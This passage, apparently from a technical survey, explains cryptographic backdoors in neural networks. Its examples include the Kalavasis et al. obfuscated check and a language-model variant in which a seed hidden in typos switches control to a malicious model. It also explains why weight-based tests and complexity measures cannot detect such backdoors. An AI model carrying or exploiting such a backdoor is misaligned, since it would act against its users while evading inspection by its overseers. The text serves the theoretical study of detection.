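Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, changed the honest procedure instead. In their setting, an honest company trains a network however it likes and then obfuscates it in three steps.

1. The company converts the network into a circuit that reads each input as a binary fraction of k digits. If changing the inputs by a small amount changes the output by at most L times as much, rounding adds an error of at most L/2^k. For L = 100 and k = 32, this is about 0.00000002.
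2. It applies iO to the circuit.
3. It converts the obfuscated circuit back into a ReLU network.

A ReLU network can't extract binary digits perfectly, because its output changes continuously while a digit jumps from 0 to 1. So the new network evaluates the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of its n inputs and takes the median of the answers. Each input can cause wrong digits in at most one copy, so more than half the copies have correct digits and the median is reliable.

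A dishonest company follows the same procedure but adds a check to the circuit before obfuscating it. If the last few digits of the inputs contain a secret seed and a valid signature of the leading digits, the circuit gives an answer of the company's choice. The circuit checks the seed by running a pseudorandom generator on it and comparing the result with a stored string r. If the company leaves the first 16 digits of each input unchanged, no input changes by more than about 0.00002.

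The theorem is that if one-way functions and iO exist, no efficient test can distinguish the honest networks from the backdoored ones, even with full access to the weights. The proof uses the stored string r.

1. Replace r, which came from the generator, with truly random bits. An efficient test that noticed the change would break the generator, since anyone can build and obfuscate a circuit around a given string.
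2. The generator stretches λ bits to 2λ bits, so a random r is almost certainly not one of its outputs. No seed can then pass the check, and the circuit has the same function as the original one.
3. iO makes the obfuscated versions of these two circuits indistinguishable. (They must have the same size, so the honest company also has to pad its circuit, which the proof leaves implicit.)

The final conversion into a network is efficient and the same for both companies, so it can't help a tester.

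Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the proof couldn't use a hard satisfiability problem in place of the pseudorandom generator. The trainer needs to generate instances that are hard on average, which a pseudorandom generator makes possible. With satisfiability, the honest circuit would contain a formula with no solution, and the backdoored circuit would contain one with a secret solution. Worst-case hardness only rules out an algorithm that succeeds on every formula. For any particular formula with a solution, a trivial test can have that solution written into it.

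The table compares the result with the two main backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues.

| Backdoor | Honest procedure | Hidden from someone with the weights? | Do altered inputs let others make new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier | Any training method | No | No |
| Cosine network | Random Fourier features | Yes | Yes |
| Obfuscated check | Any training method, then obfuscation | Yes | No |

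The honest models have to be obfuscated too because iO says nothing about how an obfuscated network compares with an ordinary one. Nor could a theorem like this cover every training method without such a step. If training involved no randomness, for instance, a tester with the data could repeat it and compare the weights one by one. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. That is plausible, but a bank that receives an obfuscated network can see that it is obfuscated and refuse to use it. The theorem matters to a bank that is willing to accept such networks, since it can't then separate the safe ones from the rest. (Obfuscation also appears in a proof that no efficient defence against backdoors works for all circuits.)

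The result also applies to simplicity, because the answer that the check unlocks can come from any circuit. Suppose the original circuit always outputs 0, and the check, here without the signature, unlocks a table of 2^20 random bits, with 20 input bits selecting the entry. The honest network's function can be described in a few bytes, but describing the other function takes about a million bits, because anyone with the seed could recover the whole table from it. Yet no efficient test can tell the two obfuscated networks apart.

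Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models. Text has no last digits to alter, so they assume a method of hiding a binary message in ordinary text, for example by choosing between correct spellings and common typos. When the hidden message contains the right seed, a second, malicious language model takes over. At one bit per word, a 256-bit seed would need a prompt with at least 256 words that could carry a typo. This version omits the signature, so someone who extracted the seed from one prompt could use it in others.

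### The cost of obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They prove that the running time is polynomial in the circuit size and the security parameter, but they give no exponents, so it could still be far too long for any computer. Converting the obfuscated circuit back into a network adds more computation. For pictures with 784 pixels, taking the median requires 1,569 evaluations of the obfuscated circuit.

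The obfuscator is a much bigger obstacle. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) made one of iO's most computationally demanding steps at least 2^118 times faster, but they write that iO remains far from practical. They estimate that this step now takes less than 10^(−31) per cent of the time it takes to run an obfuscated program. Even if the step took a nanosecond, running the program would take more than 10^24 seconds, over a million times the age of the universe.

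*Machina iO*, PSE's roadmap for making iO practical, includes a 2026 goal of obfuscating programs with 64 or more input bits. A greyscale image with 784 pixels has 6,272 input bits, and a network that classifies it needs far more gates than the simple programs researchers usually test obfuscators on.

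## How firm the hardness assumptions are

If P equalled NP, an efficient program could expose every secret described so far. It could recover a generator's seed, forge a signature or find a planted direction. P versus NP remains open, as Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The guarantees therefore rest on assumptions, and some of these have much better evidence than others.

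### Hard in the worst case

A proof that finding a hidden structure is NP-hard is the weakest support for the claim that it will stay hidden. *TrojanNet* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020), which hides one network inside another, gives such a proof. Both networks use the same weights, but a secret permutation changes their order for the hidden one. Training adjusts the weights until each network performs its own task. Even 1,000 weights have more than 10^2,567 possible orders.

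To find the hidden network, a tester has to decide whether some reordering of the weights performs another task well. NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm can do this for every list of weights, unless P = NP. But a tester only sees lists produced by training for two tasks, and the problem could be easy for all of those. The proof also doesn't compare these lists with a reference distribution, so it doesn't rule out that the training leaves a statistical trace.

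Cryptographers learned early that basing a scheme on an NP-hard problem doesn't make it secure. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on subset sum, the NP-hard problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The recipient had to be able to solve the problem, so Merkle and Hellman started with a list in which each number exceeds the sum of all earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. For a total of 24, the recipient repeatedly takes the largest number that fits, which gives 14, then 7, then 3. Merkle and Hellman disguised the list by multiplying each number by a secret number modulo another. Adi Shamir broke the scheme in 1982 by finding a way around the disguise. Subset sum is still NP-hard, but the scheme never used its hardest instances.

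NP problems may even be hard in the worst case but easy on nearly all instances that an efficient program can generate. Russell Impagliazzo called this scenario Heuristica. The closest anyone has come to ruling it out is a 2021 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara about the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that contains NP. If all of these problems are easy on average, each can be solved on every input in time 2^(O(n/log n)).

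Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that improving this bound to polynomial time is equivalent to a statement about a variant of time-bounded description length. Suppose an efficient algorithm can distinguish strings that have a short program running in t steps from strings that have none even with a time limit polynomial in t. The statement is that an efficient algorithm can then also do this when the longer limit is only t plus a polynomial in n. They also proved that a large class of standard techniques cannot establish this statement. Even a proof of it would not provide one-way functions, which require a way to generate hard instances together with their solutions.

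### A conjecture about typical instances

The result on the sparse direction in the ReLU network relies on the planted clique conjecture, which at least concerns typical instances. But no known theorem derives the conjecture from the hardness of a worst-case problem. The evidence for it is failed attempts to refute it and proofs that certain families of algorithms, such as statistical-query algorithms, can't solve the problem. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes failed attempts as worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The post says there is a better reason to believe that satisfiability is hard, because a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in NP, but no such theorem is known for planted clique.

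A known algorithm also finds planted cliques in less than exponential time. In a random network of n nodes, cliques with more than about 2 log₂ n members almost never arise by chance. A tester can therefore check every group of nodes slightly larger than that, and any clique it finds is almost certainly part of the planted one. This takes quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n.

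At a concrete size, the problem can be easier than the conjecture suggests. The earlier example hid 300 connected nodes among a million, well below the supposed limit of √n = 1,000. If the tester correctly guesses four members of the clique, it can discard every node that isn't connected to all four. This keeps the other 296 members but only one in 16 of the remaining nodes, or about 62,500. The square root of 62,500 is 250, so the 296 members are now numerous enough for an eigenvalue method to find them.

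A random guess of four nodes is right about once in 10^14 tries, and 63 out of 64 wrong guesses can be discarded because the four nodes aren't all connected. By a rough estimate, the search takes 10^24 operations, or about two weeks on a machine that performs 10^18 a second. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because if the clique has n^0.4 members, for instance, the number of nodes to guess grows with log n and the running time is again quasi-polynomial. It also doesn't break the ReLU layer in the earlier example, because the covariances are noisy and a few correct guesses eliminate far fewer of the other inputs.

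The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 don't seem to have affected how firm these assumptions are. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's guide to OpenAI's October release, has 40 headings on theoretical computer science, and none mentions planted clique, sparse PCA or lattices. One entry is an algorithm for subset sum, which is closely related to the sign-balancing problem for a single hidden unit. It takes time O(2^(0.49n)), only slightly better than the familiar 2^(n/2).

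### Lattice problems

Of the specific problems used here, the lattice problems have the best evidence of hardness. A proof shows that typical instances of learning with errors (LWE), like those of the continuous version behind the cosine network, are as hard as the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. For parameters within the range of the proof, this rules out the mistake that broke the Merkle–Hellman scheme, which was choosing an easy family of instances.

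The hardness of the worst-case problems is still an assumption, and a stronger one than P ≠ NP. The reductions start from problems that ask for an answer only to within a factor that grows with the dimension n. For factors above about √n, these problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, so they could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

Attacks on lattice problems made more news in 2026 than in most years. Nearly all of that news concerned structured lattices, in which an algebraic symmetry lets a few numbers define a large matrix. Standards bodies favor these lattices because they make keys short. The cosine network and the network with planted signs instead use matrices of independent Gaussian numbers, which have no such symmetry.

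In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so breaking a key with 128 bits of strength would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising a disguised copy of the ordinary whole-number grid, which is a different problem from LWE. The attack doesn't affect standard LWE or any of the backdoors.

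In the summer, Daniel Simon made a more ambitious claim, announcing a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved by mid-August that the algorithm discards information it needs, so fixing the analysis could not make it work.

The November results are more serious. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some structured versions of LWE in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed. Cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined the findings and published their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* on 30 November 2026. Against the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack needs vastly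 more computation than older attacks that are themselves infeasible.

An asymptotic formula can reveal little about a fixed size. Both standards use n = 256. With a base-2 logarithm and no hidden constants, n^(log n) would be 2^64, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker, but the group's estimate for the smallest versions of the standards is far above 2^1,000 quantum operations. The group expects improvements soon, but can't say whether they will make the standards easier to break. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to today's security.

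Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on unstructured lattices, which is the finding that matters for the backdoors. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, and says some of the other findings strengthen their theoretical foundation.

One result from September does concern unstructured LWE. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)). The divisor ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 when n is 1,000 to 2.6 when n is a million. The proof covers a polynomial modulus if the errors are smaller than any fixed power of n, and larger errors if the modulus grows faster than any polynomial. Neither case includes the parameters used in worst-case reductions with polynomial approximation factors, which combine a polynomial modulus with errors of about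 √n or more.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a hardness assumption that does not directly involve any of these problems. Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the standard form of satisfiability, in which one has to find values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0.

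Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^(O(n log log n/√log n)),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states only that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Both algorithms also count the solutions, and both proofs have versions that a computer has checked. A simpler refutation had appeared by late November, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported.

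The saving in the exponent is small. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables. It falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2^256, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical satisfiability solvers use.

Cryptographic secrets are safer still, because translating them into 3-SAT adds many variables. Suppose a generator has a 256-bit seed and a circuit of 20,000 gates. The usual translation gives every gate its own variable, so n is about 20,000. Trying every seed takes 2^256 runs of the generator, and to match that, the new algorithm would need an exponent almost eighty times smaller than n. At this size, the formula with a constant of 1 gives no saving. Translation also adds many variables to subset sum and the travelling salesman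 problem, so, as Fortnow points out, the algorithm gives no improvement for them. A subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would need a much faster method for 3-SAT, with a running time of 2^(n^(o(1))).

The word "subexponential" has two meanings here. The new algorithm is subexponential because the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n. When cryptographers assume subexponential security, they mean that for some ε > 0, no attack succeeds in time 2^(n^ε). The new running time is eventually larger than 2^(n^0.99), so even a problem that was exactly as hard as 3-SAT could still have subexponential security. Ordinary cryptographic security is a weaker requirement that only excludes polynomial-time attacks.

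Cryptographers have nevertheless begun to use the method. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applies it to a structured form of LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones, in a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction. The attack is subexponential only if the errors are very small, and the sizes involved are so large that the document gives no concrete point at which it overtakes conventional attacks. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that researchers in Bochum found a subexponential attack on discrete logarithms over elliptic curves, the problem behind many of today's digital signatures.

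The refutation may have done more damage to confidence in hardness assumptions than to any cryptosystem. Earlier in October, The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* had described leading cryptographers' worries about what further AI mathematics might uncover. Researchers had believed the hypothesis for 25 years, largely because nobody could refute it. The planted clique conjecture and the existence of one-way functions rest on the same kind of evidence, though far more people have tried to break one-way functions.

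### The assumptions behind obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) needs several assumptions to be true at once. In 2021 and 2022, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built it from problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. The 2022 version relies on three such problems being hard.

- Noisy linear equations modulo a large prime are hard to solve even when most of them are exact and only a few contain an error, which can be of any size.
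- There are pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.
- A certain problem related to discrete logarithms is hard in groups with a bilinear map, an operation that allows one multiplication of hidden numbers. In practice, these groups come from elliptic curves.

If any one of these assumptions fails, so does the proof, although another construction might still work. Each also needs subexponential security, because the proof goes input by input from one circuit to the other. That takes about 2^n steps for n-bit inputs, so the tester's advantage in each step has to be smaller than 2^(−n) for the total to remain negligible.

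Meeting this requirement takes very long numbers in practice. Known attacks on groups with bilinear maps take time roughly 2^(λ^(1/3)), where λ is the length of the group's numbers in bits. To push that above 2^n for a greyscale image with n = 6,272 input bits, λ would have to exceed 6,272³, or about 250 billion bits. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis hardly matters here, because these older attacks are already asymptotically much faster than 2^(o(λ)) methods with a small logarithmic saving. A large quantum computer would break the groups. Constructions that avoid bilinear maps use newer lattice assumptions, which cryptographers have had less time to attack.

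### What falls if an assumption fails

If a hardness assumption fails, a construction that relies on it loses its proof but may still be secure. Similarly, Fortnow notes that the many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis may still be true even if the hypothesis is false. The last column of the table therefore lists what an attacker might gain if each assumption fails.

| Construction | Assumption | What could happen if it fails |
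|---|---|---|
| Layer generated from a seed | One-way functions | An efficient test distinguishes the layer from coin flips |
| Signature verifier, with black-box testers | One-way functions | Outsiders forge signatures and use the backdoor |
| Cosine network | Lattice problems | An efficient test detects the backdoor in the weights |
| ReLU network | Planted clique | An efficient test detects the backdoor in the weights |
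| Planted signs | Lattice problems | Outsiders find vectors as good as the key |
| Obfuscated check | iO and one-way functions | An efficient test distinguishes backdoored networks from honest ones |
| TrojanNet | None that covers typical instances | There is no guarantee to lose |

The layer with planted signs is unusual because Bogdanov and colleagues proved, without any hardness assumption, that its weights are statistically close to those of a layer with nothing planted. If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the planting would be just as hard to detect, but the key would no longer give its holder an advantage.

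One-way functions are enough for the seeded layer, the signature verifier, and the visible circuit that compares a generator's output with a stored string. Without one-way functions, efficient tests could detect seeded layers, at least at infinitely many sizes, and the other guarantees in the table would also fail. Planting a secret is efficient, so if nobody can efficiently reverse or detect it, one can build a one-way function from it.

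A construction can also fail while its assumption holds. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search published cryptographic schemes for flaws and then checked the results themselves. They broke eight schemes, including a commitment scheme that could be opened to any message, and none of the attacks involved solving the underlying hard problem. Some used a simple algebraic operation to expose the hidden relation, and others relied on a distribution that was not what the designers had claimed. The experimental layers whose planted vector had only plus signs have a flaw of this kind.

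## What hidden structure does to complexity measures

Few researchers search networks for seeds or planted directions, but many more try to estimate how simple a trained network's function is. They do this with a complexity measure, a number computed from the network's weights or outputs. A low value can prove that the function, or something close to it, is simple, but a high value never proves that it is complex.

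### What each measure can prove

The table covers seven common measures. Quantisation rounds the weights to a small set of values, and pruning sets the least important weights to zero. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions.

| Measure | What it computes | What a low value establishes | Something simple with a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
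| Lossless compression | Size of the compressed weight file | The weights, and so the function, have a description of about that length | A layer generated from a seed |
| Quantisation and pruning | Fewest bits per weight, or fewest weights, that keep the loss within a tolerance | A network with almost the same loss has a short description | The same seeded layer |
| Rank | Number of nonzero singular values of a weight matrix | An m × n matrix of rank r needs only r(m + n) numbers | The identity matrix, which has full rank |
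| Weight norm | Square root of the sum of the squared weights | At fixed precision, few weights are nonzero | Network B in the opening example, with a weight of 1,000 |
| Generalisation bound | Upper limit on the error on new data, based on compressed size | The network will probably do well on new data | The seeded layer, for someone without the seed |
| Local learning coefficient | How fast the volume of almost equally good weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens | The architecture provides a short code for the data | A linear model with 1,000 coefficients, all equal to 1 |
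| Lempel–Ziv complexity of the outputs | Number of distinct phrases in a list of outputs | The listed outputs have a short description | A pseudorandom function |

If a network's weights can be losslessly compressed, their description length is at most the size of the compressed file plus the length of the decompression program. Anyone can verify this bound by decompressing the file and checking that it reproduces the weights exactly. A failed attempt at compression doesn't establish a lower bound.

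No algorithm can supply lower limits on description length in general. Suppose an error-free algorithm could confirm, for every number L, that some string has a description length above L. A short program could set L to a billion, try one string after another until the algorithm confirms one, and print it. That program might take only a few thousand bits, and it describes the string, so the string's description length cannot be above a billion bits. Every error-free algorithm therefore has some limit, roughly the length of its own code, and cannot confirm that any string has a description length above it.

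Weight norms have the same one-sided logic. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved an exact relation for looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and have a growing memory. Every weight θ_i is a multiple of a fixed step δ. Let N be the sum of (θ_i/δ)² over all weights, which is the squared norm in units of the step. Among all the networks that compute a function f, the smallest N is about

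K(f)/log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the description length of f. The ratio of the two quantities approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns weights into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so there are at most N of them, and recording each one's position takes about log₂ N bits. The other half stores a program in the positions of the nonzero weights. By this formula, a function with a million-bit description needs about 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size.

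A small norm proves that the function is simple. But a network can have a much larger norm than its function requires, and no algorithm can compute the smallest possible norm in every case, since that would give lower bounds on description length. Musat notes that the theorem covers only the best possible networks, not the dynamics of training.

Generalisation bounds turn a compressed size into a guarantee about new data. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, start from a standard bound that holds with probability at least 1 − q:

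error on new data ≤ error on training data + Δ·√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/q))/(2m)).

Here C is the compressed size of the network in bits, m is the number of training examples, and Δ is the range of possible errors. Lotfi and colleagues proved a version in which m counts tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. For LLaMA2-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root is about 0.57 at 16 bits per weight and 0.20 at 2 bits.

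*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models tolerate coarser rounding, which helps generalisation bounds based on compressed size improve with scale. *Requential Coding* (2026) then obtained tighter bounds than 4-bit quantisation gives, even assuming that the rounding loses no accuracy. The size of a 4-bit file is only an upper limit on a model's complexity, and a better code gave a lower limit.

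The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes the loss around a trained network's weights. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the trained network's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², these weights fill a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If w₂ has no effect on the loss, they fill a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. In a model without such redundancy, λ is half the number of parameters, however simple their values are. This is why the linear model in the table has a high λ of 500.

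In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) linked λ to description length through a code that gives short descriptions to functions that fill a large volume of weight space. For n data points, the total code length exceeds the ideal by about λ log n. They also argued that each of a network's d weights needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits to keep the loss from rising by more than ε.

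Urdshals and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98). The formula predicts a linear rise in the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but over a narrow range both can look linear. They caution that the estimates of λ are sensitive to the estimator's settings and probably differ from the true values.

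Lempel–Ziv complexity depends only on a network's outputs, so reordering or rescaling the hidden units cannot affect it. *Neural Redshift* evaluates a network with two inputs at 64 × 64 points, rounds the outputs to ten levels and runs the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm on the list. The complexity is the size of the dictionary the algorithm builds. A full grid is too large for networks with many inputs, so the paper samples points along randomly chosen lines instead. A low value then does not show that the outputs are simple elsewhere in the input space.

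### Three networks with hidden structure

The table shows how the measures respond to the seeded layer, the sparse direction in a ReLU network, and the obfuscated circuit that always outputs zero. It compares the first two with independent random weights, and the third with an obfuscated network that contains a secret table of about a million random bits.

| Measure | Seeded layer | Sparse direction, θ = 0.2 | Obfuscated zero |
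|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless compression | No change | No known efficient method finds the saving | High for both |
| Quantisation and pruning | No change | 300 columns have 0.07% more variance | Same for both |
| Singular values | No change | The largest stays in the usual range | Same for both |
| Weight norm | No change | Square rises by 0.14 standard deviations | High for both |
| Generalisation bound | No change without the seed | No noticeable change | Same for both |
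| LLC estimate | No change | No noticeable change | Same for both |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | No change | No noticeable change | Lowest possible for both |

The argument about compressors extends to every efficient measure of the seeded layer, because checking whether a measure is below a cut-off is an efficient test. Each such measure therefore has almost exactly the same distribution on seeded layers as on layers made by coin flips. This includes measures designed to estimate description length directly, such as the block decomposition method in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026), which adds up estimates for small blocks.

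The generalisation bound adds a term to the training error that grows with the length of the network's description, which is about 36,000 bits with the seed and 16 million without it. For a classifier trained on a million examples, the term is 0.11 for someone who has the seed and 2.4 for everyone else. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless without the seed.

If the builder fixed the first layer before seeing any training data, however, that layer can count as part of the architecture. Only the 16,000 bits of output weights then need describing, and the added term falls to 0.07. Lotfi and colleagues describe a similar method, in which a random seed reproduces the model's initial weights and only the changes made in training need a long code. These bounds penalize the weights' dependence on the training data, so a network can have a good bound even if its fixed layers are very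 complex.

The sparse direction is a different kind of test because it makes the weights only slightly simpler. In the earlier example, planting a direction that involves 300 inputs saves only about 8,500 bits out of 16 trillion. A measure that doesn't respond to this change therefore estimates the complexity correctly but misses the backdoor.

The hidden structure barely changes the individual measures. The weights on each of the 300 inputs have a variance of 1 + θ/300, or 1.0007, and this increase is smaller than the sampling error of 0.0014, so rounding and pruning work almost exactly as before. The squared norm rises by one part in five million, and the planted direction is too weak to push any singular value out of the usual range. For a typical input of length 1, the average ReLU output changes by about one part in ten million, so the outputs don't reveal the backdoor either.

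The obfuscated zero function is the hardest case because the function itself is as simple as possible. Under the assumptions behind obfuscation, no efficient test can distinguish its network from the one with the secret table, which only a 256-bit seed unlocks, so no efficient measure can be right about the complexity of both networks.

1. Suppose a measure is efficient, and a low value always means that the exact function has a short description.
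2. The function with the table almost certainly has a description length of more than a million bits, so the measure must be high for it.
3. Since no efficient test can separate the networks, the measure is almost certainly high for the zero function too.

By the same argument, an efficient measure that is usually low for the zero function must also usually be low for the function with the table. The losslessly compressed size is high for both networks. The weight norm is also high, because they contain many weights equal to 1 and −1, although a network with every weight set to zero would also compute the zero function. Lempel–Ziv complexity is low for both, because ordinary inputs almost never contain the seed, so the listed outputs are all zero.

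### Rotating the weights before rounding

Weight statistics can also change without any cryptography while the function stays the same. One example comes from storing language models with four bits per weight, which allows at most 16 values. Each group of weights shares one scale, set by the largest weight in the group, so a single outlier leaves only a few coarse steps for all the other weights.

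*QuIP#* (2024) reduces the outliers by rotating each weight matrix before rounding. Suppose a unit has weights (9, 1, 1, 1) and receives the input (2, 1, 0, 1), so its output is 18 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 20. The rotation replaces the weights with four signed sums of them, each divided by 2, using the sign patterns + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − +. This gives (6, 4, 4, 4). The same operation turns the input into (2, 0, 1, 1), and the output is still 12 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 20. The largest weight has fallen from 9 to 6, but the sum of the squared weights is still 84.

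This operation is a Hadamard transform. It can also create outliers, for example by turning (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0), so QuIP# first flips the signs of randomly chosen entries. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) attributes the problem to interference, where several large entries can add up in the same place under a fixed transform. Random signs prevent this on average.

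*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) bounds the ratio of the largest of d numbers to their root-mean-square value. This ratio can be as high as √d, but after a random rotation it is at most √(2 ln 2d) on average, whatever the original numbers were. For d = 2,048, these limits are 45 and 4.1. In a real matrix of activations (the values passed between layers), Jokar measured a drop in the ratio from 28 to 5, a gain of about 2.5 bits of precision per number.

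*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) built most of the rotations into the weights. One matrix rotates its output and the next reverses the rotation. The normalisation step between them divides by the vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change, so the network still computes the same function. After these rotations, LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy with its weights and activations stored in four bits.

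Multiplying a weight matrix W by a rotation Q doesn't change its singular values, because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW. Its rank and sum of squares therefore stay the same, but the largest weight, the number of weights near zero and the size of the compressed file can all change. A rotation can turn weights of (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Pruning could remove three of the original four weights without loss, but none of the rotated ones. This rotation makes the network appear simpler by a measure based on quantisation, but more complex by one based on pruning.

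Later methods go beyond fixed rotations. SpinQuant (2025) learns its rotations from data, while FlatQuant (2025) and WUSH (2026) use more general invertible maps that also stretch the weights, which changes their singular values. Jokar's survey classifies 43 methods of this kind. The benefit depends on the number format. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which blocks of 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two, rotating within each block helps, but one fixed rotation across all the blocks does serious damage. The largest mixture-of-experts models that companies released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 use no such transform for those weights.

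The true LLC, λ, is more robust because a rotation or rescaling that preserves the network's function for all weights also preserves the loss at corresponding nearby points. But the usual estimator samples weights near the trained ones and penalises distance from the trained weights, so rescaling the units can still change the estimate.

Anyone who looks for this structure can still find it. Applying the same Hadamard transform again restores the original weights, including the outliers, apart from some reversed signs. The random rotation changes the statistics almost as thoroughly as a cryptographic construction would, but one guess is enough to undo it.

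### How close the weights are to compressible ones

A measure might report the complexity of the simplest network that small changes to the weights can reach. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studied this idea in tanh networks with one hidden layer. Here the rank of a network means the smallest number of hidden units that can compute exactly the same function, not the rank of a weight matrix.

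This rank is easy to compute. A network has more units than it needs only if

- a unit's outgoing weight is zero,
- a unit's incoming weight is zero, so it only adds a constant, or
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias, or exactly opposite ones, so they can merge into one.

An algorithm can find the rank of a network with h units in about h log h steps by removing and merging units until none of these conditions holds. Nobody can therefore hide unnecessary units in these shallow networks. But a network with a short description can still have a high rank. For example, a layer of 1,000 units generated from a seed will almost certainly have rank 1,000.

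The difficulty starts when the weights can change. The proximate rank is the lowest rank that a network can reach if each weight and bias changes by at most ε. For example, a network might have three units with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and biases of 1.00, 1.15 and 1.20. If ε is 0.1, all three biases can change to 1.10, so the units can merge and the proximate rank is 1.

Farrugia-Roberts gives a fast algorithm that goes through the units in order, adds each one to an existing group if it is within ε of the group's first member, and otherwise starts a new group. In this example, it starts groups at 1.00 and 1.15 and puts 1.20 in the second, so it returns 2. The algorithm never returns less than the proximate rank, so it is another one-sided test.

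Finding the exact proximate rank is a covering problem. Each unit's incoming weight and bias are the coordinates of a point in the plane. Units can merge if their points fit in a square with sides of length 2ε, so the proximate rank is at most r if r such squares cover all the points. (This assumes that the weights are positive and large enough to rule out the other ways of removing units.) Farrugia-Roberts showed how to arrange points so that they encode a logical formula and a small enough cover exists only if the formula has a solution. Deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is therefore NP-complete, or as hard as satisfiability.

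This result is about the worst case, and Farrugia-Roberts warns against overstating it. The proof relies on networks that lie between several low-rank alternatives, and training may never produce one. Clustering data is also NP-complete in general, yet simple algorithms often do it well. The theorem also covers only one kind of compressibility. A high proximate rank doesn't rule out a much smaller network that computes almost the same function with very different weights.

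### From a high value to a complex function

Complexity measures provide much of the evidence for simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to represent or learn simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) drew random weights for networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network computes one of 2^128 possible functions. The functions that came up most often all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity.

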